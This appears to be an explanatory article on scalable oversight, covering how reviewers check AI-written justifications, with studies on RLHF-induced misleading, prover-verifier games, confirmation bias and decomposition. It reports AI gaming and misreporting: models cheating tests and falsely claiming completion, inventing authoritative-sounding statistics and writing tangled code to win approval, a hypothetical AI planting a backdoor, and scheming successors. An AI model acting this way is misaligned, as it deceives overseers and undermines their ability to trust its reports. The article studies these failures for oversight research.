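# Evaluating AI reasoning that overseers cannot verify

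## Why an overseer may be unable to check an AI's reasoning

People who give serious work to AI systems have to decide whether to accept the results. This is easy for a short translation or a small program, because a competent person can check all of it. It gets harder as the work becomes longer, more technical, or further removed from anything the person can observe. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the search for methods that would keep such decisions reliable even when the AI system knows more than the person judging it.

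The *overseer* is the person or committee that must decide whether to accept an AI system's answer, or a weaker AI system standing in for them. The answer usually comes with a *justification*, the reasons the AI system offers for it. A justification may be a mathematical proof, a prose argument, a report of experiments, or a chain of thought (the working that a language model writes out before it answers).

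*Verification* means accepting a claim because you have checked the grounds for it yourself. *Trust* means accepting it because of what you believe about its source, or about whoever did the checking. In a talk at the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a string theory textbook written by professors (Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*). To find out whether the book is correct, you can learn string theory and read it, or you can look into the professors, their reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix verification and trust, including some that look like pure checking. For example, a detective finds a detailed, consistent alibi persuasive partly because an ordinary human suspect would struggle to invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

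Suppose a company has an AI system working on its own successor. The system proposes a change to how the company trains the next model and submits a 400-page case that the change is safe. The case includes code, mathematics, several hundred experiments and a long closing argument. A review team must approve or reject the change.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme in which each generation of AI agents, working with human researchers, would estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming, meaning not pursuing a hidden aim. If the estimate is high enough, the developer would deploy the new agents, which would then help assess the generation after them. If the developer mistakenly approved unsafe agents, those agents would help make the next assessment.

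### An answer and its justification

Checking an answer is a separate task from checking its justification, and one can take far more work than the other. If an AI system is asked to split 8051 into two smaller factors and answers 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, however the system reached it. It might have noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or it might have written a page of nonsense and reached the right numbers by luck. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a larger example, the product of two 1000-digit primes. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difference.

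An overseer given only the claim that 8051 has no factor below 83 (apart from 1) cannot check it by multiplying. He has to divide 8051 by each of the 22 primes below 83, and a mistake in any of these divisions could make him miss a factor.

A claim is easier to check, though, when the AI system supplies a better justification. If the system also gives the factorisation 83 × 97, the overseer only needs to confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, by dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so there can be no prime factor smaller than 83.

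Most safety claims have the same form as the no-factor claim. "The change is safe" means that the successor will not do serious harm in any of a very large number of situations. One bad transcript would refute this, but no single good transcript can establish it. No one knows of a fact about AI training that would play the role unique factorisation plays for the no-factor claim.

### Four reasons checking fails

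The most obvious obstacle is length. An overseer might be able to understand every page of an AI's reasoning but not have time to read it all. At an hour a page, which is not slow for technical material, one reader would need ten working weeks to read 400 pages, and the company may want an answer within days. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make this worse, because an assessment may draw on far more results than a human team would produce, with more ways for those results to depend on one another without anyone noticing.

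Extra time does little for an overseer who lacks the skill. Carlsmith suspects that a group of average crowd workers asked to judge a new piece of string theory wouldn't understand it, even if they could train, split up the work and hold debates. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, made the general point with a graph in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI improves, it can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that unaided humans can reliably judge stays the same.

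Sometimes the overseer has enough time and skill but cannot see the evidence. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives the example of nutritional supplements. Testing whether a pill contains what the label claims takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take it and see how they feel. The review team has much the same problem with the experiments in the 400-page case. A table of results looks the same whether the AI system ran the experiment properly, ran it eleven times and kept the best run, or never ran it.

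Some questions have no agreed test of success. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to drop it.

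Physicists could correct their mistakes through experiments, but the review team can't give the successor a chance to do serious damage and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, or readings from inside the network. Somebody then has to judge how much this evidence shows about what the successor would do if it had that chance.

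The remedy depends on which obstacle the overseer faces. Hiring more reviewers helps when the reasoning is long, but not when none of them has the skill to check it. Raw logs and permission to rerun experiments help when evidence is hidden. Where no test of success exists, a team with all the logs, expertise and time it needed could still not find out whether its verdict was right. The 400-page case presents all of these problems, in different chapters.

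### When the verdict becomes the reward

If reviewers wrongly pass a single case, the company makes one bad decision. But developers also use such verdicts to train AI systems through reinforcement learning. The system makes many attempts, people or other models score them, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more frequent, so an overseer's mistakes compound.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose 90% of an AI system's safety cases are sound, and reviewers pass only 60% of those because honest cases include doubts and sometimes a failed test. Another 9% contain a crude error, and reviewers pass 5% of them. The last 1% contain a subtle error, and reviewers pass 95% of them because they nearly always miss it. At the start, only about one accepted case in forty is unsound, so the reviewing looks decent.

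If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of case by its acceptance rate, and the results are rescaled to total 100%, the crude errors vanish almost at once. The ratio of subtle errors to sound cases grows by a factor of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, every round. After ten rounds, subtle errors make up 52% of everything the system writes, and nearly two thirds of what the reviewers accept is unsound, even though the reviewers are as accurate on each kind of case as they were at the start.

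Real training algorithms follow more complicated rules, and a system can only learn a trick that it happens to try at some point, but training still pushes in the same direction, even if the system isn't plotting anything. The overseer's errors must have a pattern, though, because a system can't learn to exploit purely random errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that human raters err in regular, predictable ways, so a system that learns their feedback faithfully also learns their errors. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that, in research, training for approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

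They add that an AI system may make mistakes no human would think to look for, such as an agent naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so tipping off the model it is supposed to be testing.

Current systems already show some of this behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show whether training on mistaken verdicts caused the behaviour. Cheating is also unusually easy to catch on impossible tasks, because any claim of success must be false, an advantage the team reading the 400-page case doesn't have.

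### Whether checking is easier than producing

How much of this an overseer can overcome depends partly on whether work is generally easier to check than to do, which alignment researchers have argued over for years. If it is, a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger worker, and companies could sensibly hand a good deal of safety research to AI systems.

Leike thinks that checking work is easier than doing it. His formal example comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples, such as sudoku, or a website like Instagram, which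 takes engineers years to build but a visitor very little time to try out. Leike's 2022 essay adds sport, where spectators who could never play can see who is winning, and smartphones, which shoppers can compare without being able to build one. It also cites employment, since a firm would gain little by hiring if assessing a job took as long as doing it.

His most interesting evidence comes from academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, and the reviewers together spend perhaps 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee instead accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since two committees with the same blind spot can make the same mistakes.

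The argument from NP is also limited. Computer scientists defined NP as a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easy for problems outside the class. For some of those, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

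Leike's answer to such hard cases is that an overseer who can't follow a program can reject it. He admits that this could be wasteful, because some of the rejected work will have been correct. He also grants that work from an adversary may be much harder to judge. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would pass the code. If the reviewer can't safely run the code either, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

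Yudkowsky is concerned with the effects of carrying out an AI system's plans. A system smarter than its overseers searches options that they would never consider, and its outputs take effect through a world that nobody fully understands. If people could foresee every effect of its plan, he argues, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that humans could not check beforehand any AI output powerful enough to end the danger from AI. He compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who receives a correct design for an air conditioner and still can't see why the air comes out cold.

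An overseer can sometimes check an answer it couldn't have found, just as a pocket calculator can confirm the factors of a number that it could never have factored. It is much more plausible that an overseer can't check a plan when it can't try the plan out first. The thirteenth-century reader could test the design by building the machine and feeling the air.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that buyers can easily check even everyday products. In an essay on his disagreements with fellow researcher Paul Christiano (Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*), he gives the keyboard, desk and refrigerator in his house as examples. He says that researching any of them in depth would usually reveal a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix, and that manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws buyers don't notice. He expects AI-made alignment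 research to go wrong in the same way, because the people ordering it don't know what to look for. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of an old argument about portable air conditioners and his impression of other products. One reader replied that anyone who looks hard enough will find faults in any product, and that a buyer only needs to choose well for the effort he can put in.

Leike and Wentworth both use shopping as an example and reach opposite conclusions, but they give the shopper different tasks. Leike's shopper ranks phones on things that shoppers notice, like the battery and the feel in the hand, while Wentworth's has to spot a fault that nobody told him to look for. Most of Leike's examples involve work that is scored, products that people can try, or dealings that last long enough for people to discover a bad judgment. Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's examples involve work whose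 flaws stay hidden or emerge too late to matter. The review team can treat the code and the repeatable experiments as work of Leike's kind, but the closing argument that the successor is safe is much more like the work in Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's examples.

Leike also has an argument that doesn't depend on examples. If alignment research were as hard to judge as to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again, which would be strange. But he also writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, so by his own account this is already partly the case.

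Carlsmith's way of sorting research by how easily it can be judged seems more useful here than a general law in either direction. The easiest work to judge is work that aims to improve a measurable number. Ordinary science is harder, but its theories make predictions that experimenters can test. What he calls conceptual research is hardest, because people have no experiment or proof to rely on and can only think about the argument, which he finds humans have a poor record of doing well. An overall safety case is closer to conceptual research when a failed test would be too dangerous to risk. He points out that rocket and nuclear engineers handle this problem without any fancy philosophy, by extending a rich, well-tested understanding to the cases where they can't risk being wrong. The review team would need to understand equally well how changes in training affect an AI system.

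## Correct, convincing and checkable justifications

A justification is *correct* if its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion as strongly as its author claims. It is *convincing* if it makes the overseer more confident in the answer, and *checkable* if this particular overseer tends to accept it when it is correct and reject it when it is not. A justification can have any one of these properties without the others, but they are easy to confuse because the justifications in a good textbook have all three.

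Suppose one chapter of a safety case relies on a sound argument from a branch of mathematics that none of the reviewers know. They can't follow it, and reading it doesn't make them more confident. The argument is correct, but for them it is neither convincing nor checkable. Another chapter contains a table of results from experiments that the AI system never ran. The table convinces the reviewers, but it is neither correct nor checkable. A third chapter rests on the claim that 8051 is 83 × 91. The reviewers multiply the two numbers, get 7553, and reject the chapter. Its justification is checkable, but neither correct nor convincing.

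A single verdict can't show whether a justification is checkable. Reviewers who accept a real table of results are right, but only by luck if they would also have accepted a fake one. To measure how people handle wrong justifications, researchers have to show them many, mixed in with correct ones, and count how many of each kind they accept.

### How much an acceptance tells the overseer

The count produces two rates: the share of correct justifications that the overseer accepts, and the share of incorrect ones that he accepts, which is his *false acceptance rate*. Call them a and b, and call his confidence before reading p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives his confidence after he accepts:

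p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose an overseer starts out 70% confident that a justification is correct, and accepts 95% of correct justifications but also 60% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 such justifications, 700 are correct and he accepts 665 of them. The other 300 are incorrect and he accepts 180. So 665 of the 845 justifications he accepts are correct, or 79%, which is only nine points above his initial confidence. If he cuts his false acceptance rate to 20%, he accepts only 60 incorrect justifications, and his confidence after accepting one rises to 92%.

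| False acceptance rate | Confidence after accepting | Confidence after rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 5% | 98% | 11% |

In the top row he accepts good and bad justifications equally often, so he learns nothing from his verdict, however impressed he was. Getting better at recognising correct justifications would barely help him. If he accepted all of them instead of 95%, but still accepted 60% of the incorrect ones, his confidence after accepting would rise by less than one percentage point.

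Overseers seldom know their false acceptance rate, because measuring it requires justifications that someone else knows to be wrong. The rate also depends on who writes the justifications, and it rises when training on the overseers' verdicts removes the errors they would catch.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) certify a review only if it accepts a false claim with at most some small probability, whatever strategy the AI system uses, and accepts a true claim from an honest system with at least some high probability. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts. He picks one of its requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If there is a conflict, he has a known minimum chance of finding one, and clever wording can't change that chance.

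More checks catch more false claims, but reviewers make mistakes, so each check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. As an invented example, suppose a false claim passes each check at most 75% of the time, and reviewers' mistakes make a true claim fail 1% of the time. With six checks, reviewers would accept at most 18% of false claims and 94% of true ones. With twenty, they would accept at most 0.3% of false claims, but only 82% of true ones. Reviewers also need a basis for the 75% figure. For a schedule, it comes from the list of requirements, but the closing argument of a safety case has no such list.

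Most researchers score answers rather than justifications, because they can check an answer against an answer key. A right answer with a bad argument therefore counts as correct in most of the experiments below.

### Training on approval

A developer can raise the false acceptance rate without meaning to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval, usually through a second model that predicts it. The researchers applied it to two language models that were small for the time, with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering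 had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. To measure false acceptance, the researchers looked only at cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. For question answering, false acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward based on human judgements of the same task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

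The question-answering model learned to invent authoritative-sounding statistics, quote the passage selectively and avoid contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model learned to write tangled code that the judges gave up trying to read. They instead ran a few tests, usually three to five, which the faulty programs passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

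Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. For programming, however, the researchers had too few human judgements to train on, so instead of human approval they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Those results matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another. Reviewers also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. A reviewer with a week might have caught more, though the systems to review in 2026 are also far more capable.

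### Whether a justification helps anyone catch an error

The false acceptance rate measures how often people miss errors, but not whether the justification contributed to those misses. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate the justification's effect. It defines *error verifiability* as the degree to which a justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

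The researchers collect verdicts on each answer twice, once from raters who see only the answer and once from raters who also see the justification. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the rater who saw no justification accepted it. They then calculate how often raters who saw the justification reached the correct verdict in each group, and average the four rates with equal weight.

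Weighting the groups equally prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, such a rater reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time. On the balanced measure, the rater gets a perfect score of 1 for each of the two groups of right answers and 0 for each of the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

The questions came from two mathematics benchmarks, one at grade-school and one at competition level, and three benchmarks of mostly factual questions. Because human judgements at that scale would have cost too much, three small commercial AI models served as raters. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems. They report high agreement, but the figure is about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which many statisticians would call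 moderate.

The undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, and the gap is about four judgements out of 152, too few to show that justifications did harm. The justifications didn't help much, probably because these students could work out many of the problems themselves.

When the raters were AIs, better models did not write justifications that were easier to verify. DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of the grade-school problems correctly and scored 0.569 on the balanced measure, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 78% correctly and scored 0.804. Most of the difference in scores came from the wrong answers, which raters were much worse at spotting when DeepSeek-V3 had written the justification. However, DeepSeek-V3 gave few wrong answers to measure, and these may have been on unusually awkward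 questions.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two open models through training, which provides a later, partial test of Wen and colleagues' finding. In preference training, a developer shows a model pairs of responses and trains it towards the preferred one. Before this stage, justifications from one of the models, Tulu, led raters to catch 71.7% of the wrong answers to grade-school maths problems that they would otherwise have accepted. Afterwards, the figure was 60.2%. On the competition problems it fell only from 62.6% to 60.2%, and on one of the factual benchmarks it rose slightly. The falls in mathematics are in the direction Wen and colleagues would have predicted, but the effect is uneven, and the raters were AI models rather than people.

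The researchers then tried to improve existing justifications without changing the answers. They had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a precise professional style, or in simpler language. All three styles lowered the score on grade-school mathematics for every model tested, by up to 0.080, and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. To warn readers of possible mistakes, the researchers also rewrote the justifications in which a model had the least confidence so that they sounded uncertain. The gain was usually below 0.02, and hedging every justification worked about as well as hedging selectively, because a model's confidence often doesn't indicate when it is wrong.

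Two methods did help. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the justification with several other attempts at the same question, looks for disagreements, and rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps stand out. This raised the score on mathematics by 0.024 to 0.083, mostly by helping raters catch wrong answers. It did not work reliably on factual questions, where a model can repeat the same false belief in every attempt. For those, the researchers used *oracle-rephrase*, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim, and the rewritten justification visibly flags any that are wrong or impossible to verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

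Both methods give the rater information that the original justification didn't contain, while restyling only rearranges what was already there. But the oracle was a much stronger model than the ones whose mistakes it marked, and a rater who reads its notes is largely trusting its verdict. A team reviewing its company's most capable system may not have a stronger checker.

### Training a model to be checkable

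Instead of repairing justifications afterwards, a developer can train a model to write ones that a weaker checker can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI, adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles, and its prompt tells it which to play. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The training goes in rounds:

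1. The researchers collect a balanced set of right and wrong solutions and train the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and score well, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and score well.
3. They stop once the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones, because the verifier can no longer tell them apart.
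4. They mix the new solutions into the verifier's training set, and start again with a fresh verifier and a fresh prover.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier a stream of errors selected to fool it, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't get. If the verifier learns to reject them, its false acceptance rate will be low even against an opponent. The helpful prover then has to write in a way that a dishonest one can't easily copy.

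Kirchner and colleagues state the goal as two conditions. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same type. They prove that in an idealised version of the game, where a prover can be any function, a stable outcome exists exactly when both conditions hold. The proof doesn't guarantee that real neural networks will meet these conditions, so the researchers had to measure how close the networks came.

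For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways at once, and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, grew slower and less accurate at judging them. With the game, by contrast, contractors could by the last round judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the starting model, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. A sneaky prover also needed more and more training steps to find a way to deceive the verifier.

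The method worked when the verifier's training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily anticipate its mistakes.

The helpful prover's solutions were more readable, but it never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

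Overseers also need to recognize deceptive solutions. Over the rounds, contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The results for the sneaky prover come from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, but the decline makes sense because the verifier trains on each new batch of deceptive solutions and the contractors don't. The game also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong mathematics, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to train AI critics.

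Kim and Lee try to make answers checkable without losing accuracy by splitting the prover's job between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check. A sneaky version of the translator is given the right answer and writes a justification for a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A single prover that they trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%.

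The tax practically disappeared, but the comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The single prover lost far more accuracy than the one at OpenAI had, and Kim and Lee say this may be because it had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. They also ran no test with people, so it is still a guess, based on samples that look shorter and better organised, that the translations are easier for humans to check. The translator only has to keep the solver's answer and can give a completely different argument for it, so a reader who checks the translation may learn little about how the solver reached that answer.

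Another way to change the game is to stop training the verifier. Zhang and colleagues describe 2025 work by Amit and colleagues in which a fixed program, written by hand, questions the model about each answer. The program must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, not just the provers that appeared in training. Because somebody has to write that program, the approach only works for problems with a known checking procedure. The games of Kirchner and of Kim and Lee have a similar restriction. Both need a large set of problems with known answers to decide which solutions count as wrong, and nobody has such a set for safety cases.

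### What the overseer believed beforehand

An overseer's verdict on a justification also depends on what they thought of the AI system before reading it, and on whether the justification looks like the work of someone who knows the subject.

Zhu and colleagues cite several experiments in which people agreed with an AI system more often when it gave explanations, whether or not it was right. Interventions that force people to stop and think before they accept an answer reduced overreliance, but didn't make people better at telling when they should rely on the system. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 fact-checking experiment in which AI explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

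Chain of thought may add to the problem because it looks like a person thinking. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model seems able to reason when it says that it is reconsidering an assumption or weighing the evidence, and that its reputation for superior knowledge then makes it seem worth deferring to. They also cite research suggesting that an explanation can win trust even when its content is random. But their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and they say that chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Such effects are better supported for explanations in general than for the long chains of thought that current models display.

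Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what happens when an overseer expects the system to be right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They saw its answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

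After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But they finished with 74% of answers correct (73% for those with the extra guidance), and GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. They would have done as well by accepting all its answers without doing the research.

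The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Several had looked for something that contradicted the AI system, found nothing, and counted that as confirmation. Finding nothing is weak evidence when you don't know where to look, and the guidance didn't help much with that. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that only 39% of the guidance's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

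One participant admitted to leaning towards the AI system's answer because the system was right more often than not. That is a reasonable way to bet on the answer, but an overseer who does the same counts the same information twice. In the worked example, the overseer's 70% starting confidence already includes what he knows about the system's record. If he also uses that record to settle every doubtful case in the system's favour, he will accept nearly all the incorrect justifications along with the correct ones. This puts him in the top row of the table, where his acceptance adds nothing to the 70%.

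In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with a language model. *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that this made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Those who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, those who didn't got 69%, and the model alone got 75%. The procedure was much simpler than a full debate, in which the two sides also answer each other.

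Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. The original explanation was that participants questioned the model skilfully. But on the factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average (4.5 turns from the human, against 5.6 for a wrong one), and participants did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise took the model's word. Harder questions would also produce longer conversations, so the pattern isn't conclusive. If Recchia and colleagues are right, participants helped mostly by filling gaps in the model's knowledge, and the benefit will shrink as those gaps close.

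## Breaking an argument into parts that can be checked

Someone who can't judge a 400-page argument may still be able to judge any single page of it. *Decomposition* means splitting a question or an argument into parts small enough to check separately. The hypothesis is that people can combine easy judgements into one that would be too hard to make directly. Long division works this way. Few people can see at a glance that 83 goes into 7553 exactly 91 times, but anyone who can multiply and subtract small numbers can work it out one digit at a time.

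Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the strong version, a person can take any question and either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. The weak version says only that, for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of subquestions whose answers the person can check. They must be able to check the answers at the ends of the branches directly, and every other answer assuming the ones below it are right. They must also never approve a wrong answer when the ones below it are right. Overseers have to find the split themselves under the strong version, but the AI system can supply it under the weak one.

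### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method on the strong version. They wanted to train AI systems for tasks that no person can do or judge alone, such as designing a city's transit system. In their method, *iterated amplification*, a person and several copies of a model answer questions together, and the model then learns to give the same answers by itself:

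1. The person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. After a few of these, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The researchers train the model to predict the combined answer.
4. They start again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then delegate easy questions to the model and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

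The researchers tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model has to work out where an item will be after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its place after 40 shuffles, you can ask where it will be after 20, and then where an item starting from there will be after 20 more. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. In another toy test, EleutherAI, an open research group, later used decomposition to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic that it couldn't otherwise do.

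For real tasks, Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often do better than any individual. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no office politics, and working together only has to help a little. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. However, an organisation's employees can spend years on one part of a job, and a chief engineer may understand most of it. A company that can build an aircraft might not be able to if no employee could work on it for more than 15 minutes.

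The research organisation Ought studied almost exactly that restriction. Its *Factored Cognition* asks what you could do in 15 minutes with 100 assistants, each as able as you and with 15 minutes of their own. If every assistant had another 100, you would have 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of work, but nobody would have thought about the problem for more than 15 minutes. Ought calls reasoning split into many small, mostly independent tasks like this *factored cognition*. One of Ought's examples of a question that can't be answered in 15 minutes comes from supersymmetry, a part of theoretical physics. Carlsmith's doubt about crowd workers and string theory is that any number of such assistants would be enough.

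Amplification training discards the tree of subquestions, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way. So an overseer who wants parts to check has to ask the model to provide them along with its answer.

### Splitting the safety case

Iterated amplification allows for material that is too long for the person to read. They look only at small parts of it, and split the question without having seen the rest. The team reviewing the 400-page case for a change in training could start with a tree like this:

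- The new training code does what the case claims.
  - Every altered file matches its description.
  - Nothing else has changed.
- The experiments happened as reported.
  - Raw logs exist for every run, including the failures.
  - Repeating some of the experiments gives the same results.
- The mathematical limit on how far training can shift the model's behaviour is right.
  - Each line of the derivation follows from earlier ones.
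  - The real training run meets the assumptions.
- Together, these findings make serious harm from the successor very unlikely.
  - The tests covered the kinds of situation it will meet.
  - It did not behave well only because it recognised the tests.
  - No important risk is missing from the case.

A programmer can take the first branch and a mathematician the third, so nobody has to read all 400 pages. Checking that the logs exist is almost clerical. But the last item is nearly as hard as the original question. A reviewer can't settle it even from all 400 pages, because it concerns what the case leaves out. Christiano and colleagues include a similar subquestion in their example, a comparison of two transit designs, which is to search for any risks. They add that combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks to accept. The review team would likewise have to decide what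 probability counts as "very unlikely".

### How errors add up

Suppose the case depends on 200 necessary steps, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%. For a 95% chance that all are right, each step would need to be right about 99.97% of the time, which allows roughly one error in 3,900 steps. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their toy problems, where accuracy fell slightly with each added level of subquestions.

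The 37% depends on the steps being independent and all being necessary. If the steps could only fail together, through a single misunderstanding, the chance that they are all right would still be 99.5%. If the case offers three independent arguments for a claim, each sufficient on its own and 80% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is right is 99.2%. A safety case is therefore stronger when it supports its main claims with several short arguments rather than one long chain.

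If reviewers check all 200 steps, catch nine in ten errors and have them repaired, the chance that the whole argument is right rises from 37% to 90%.

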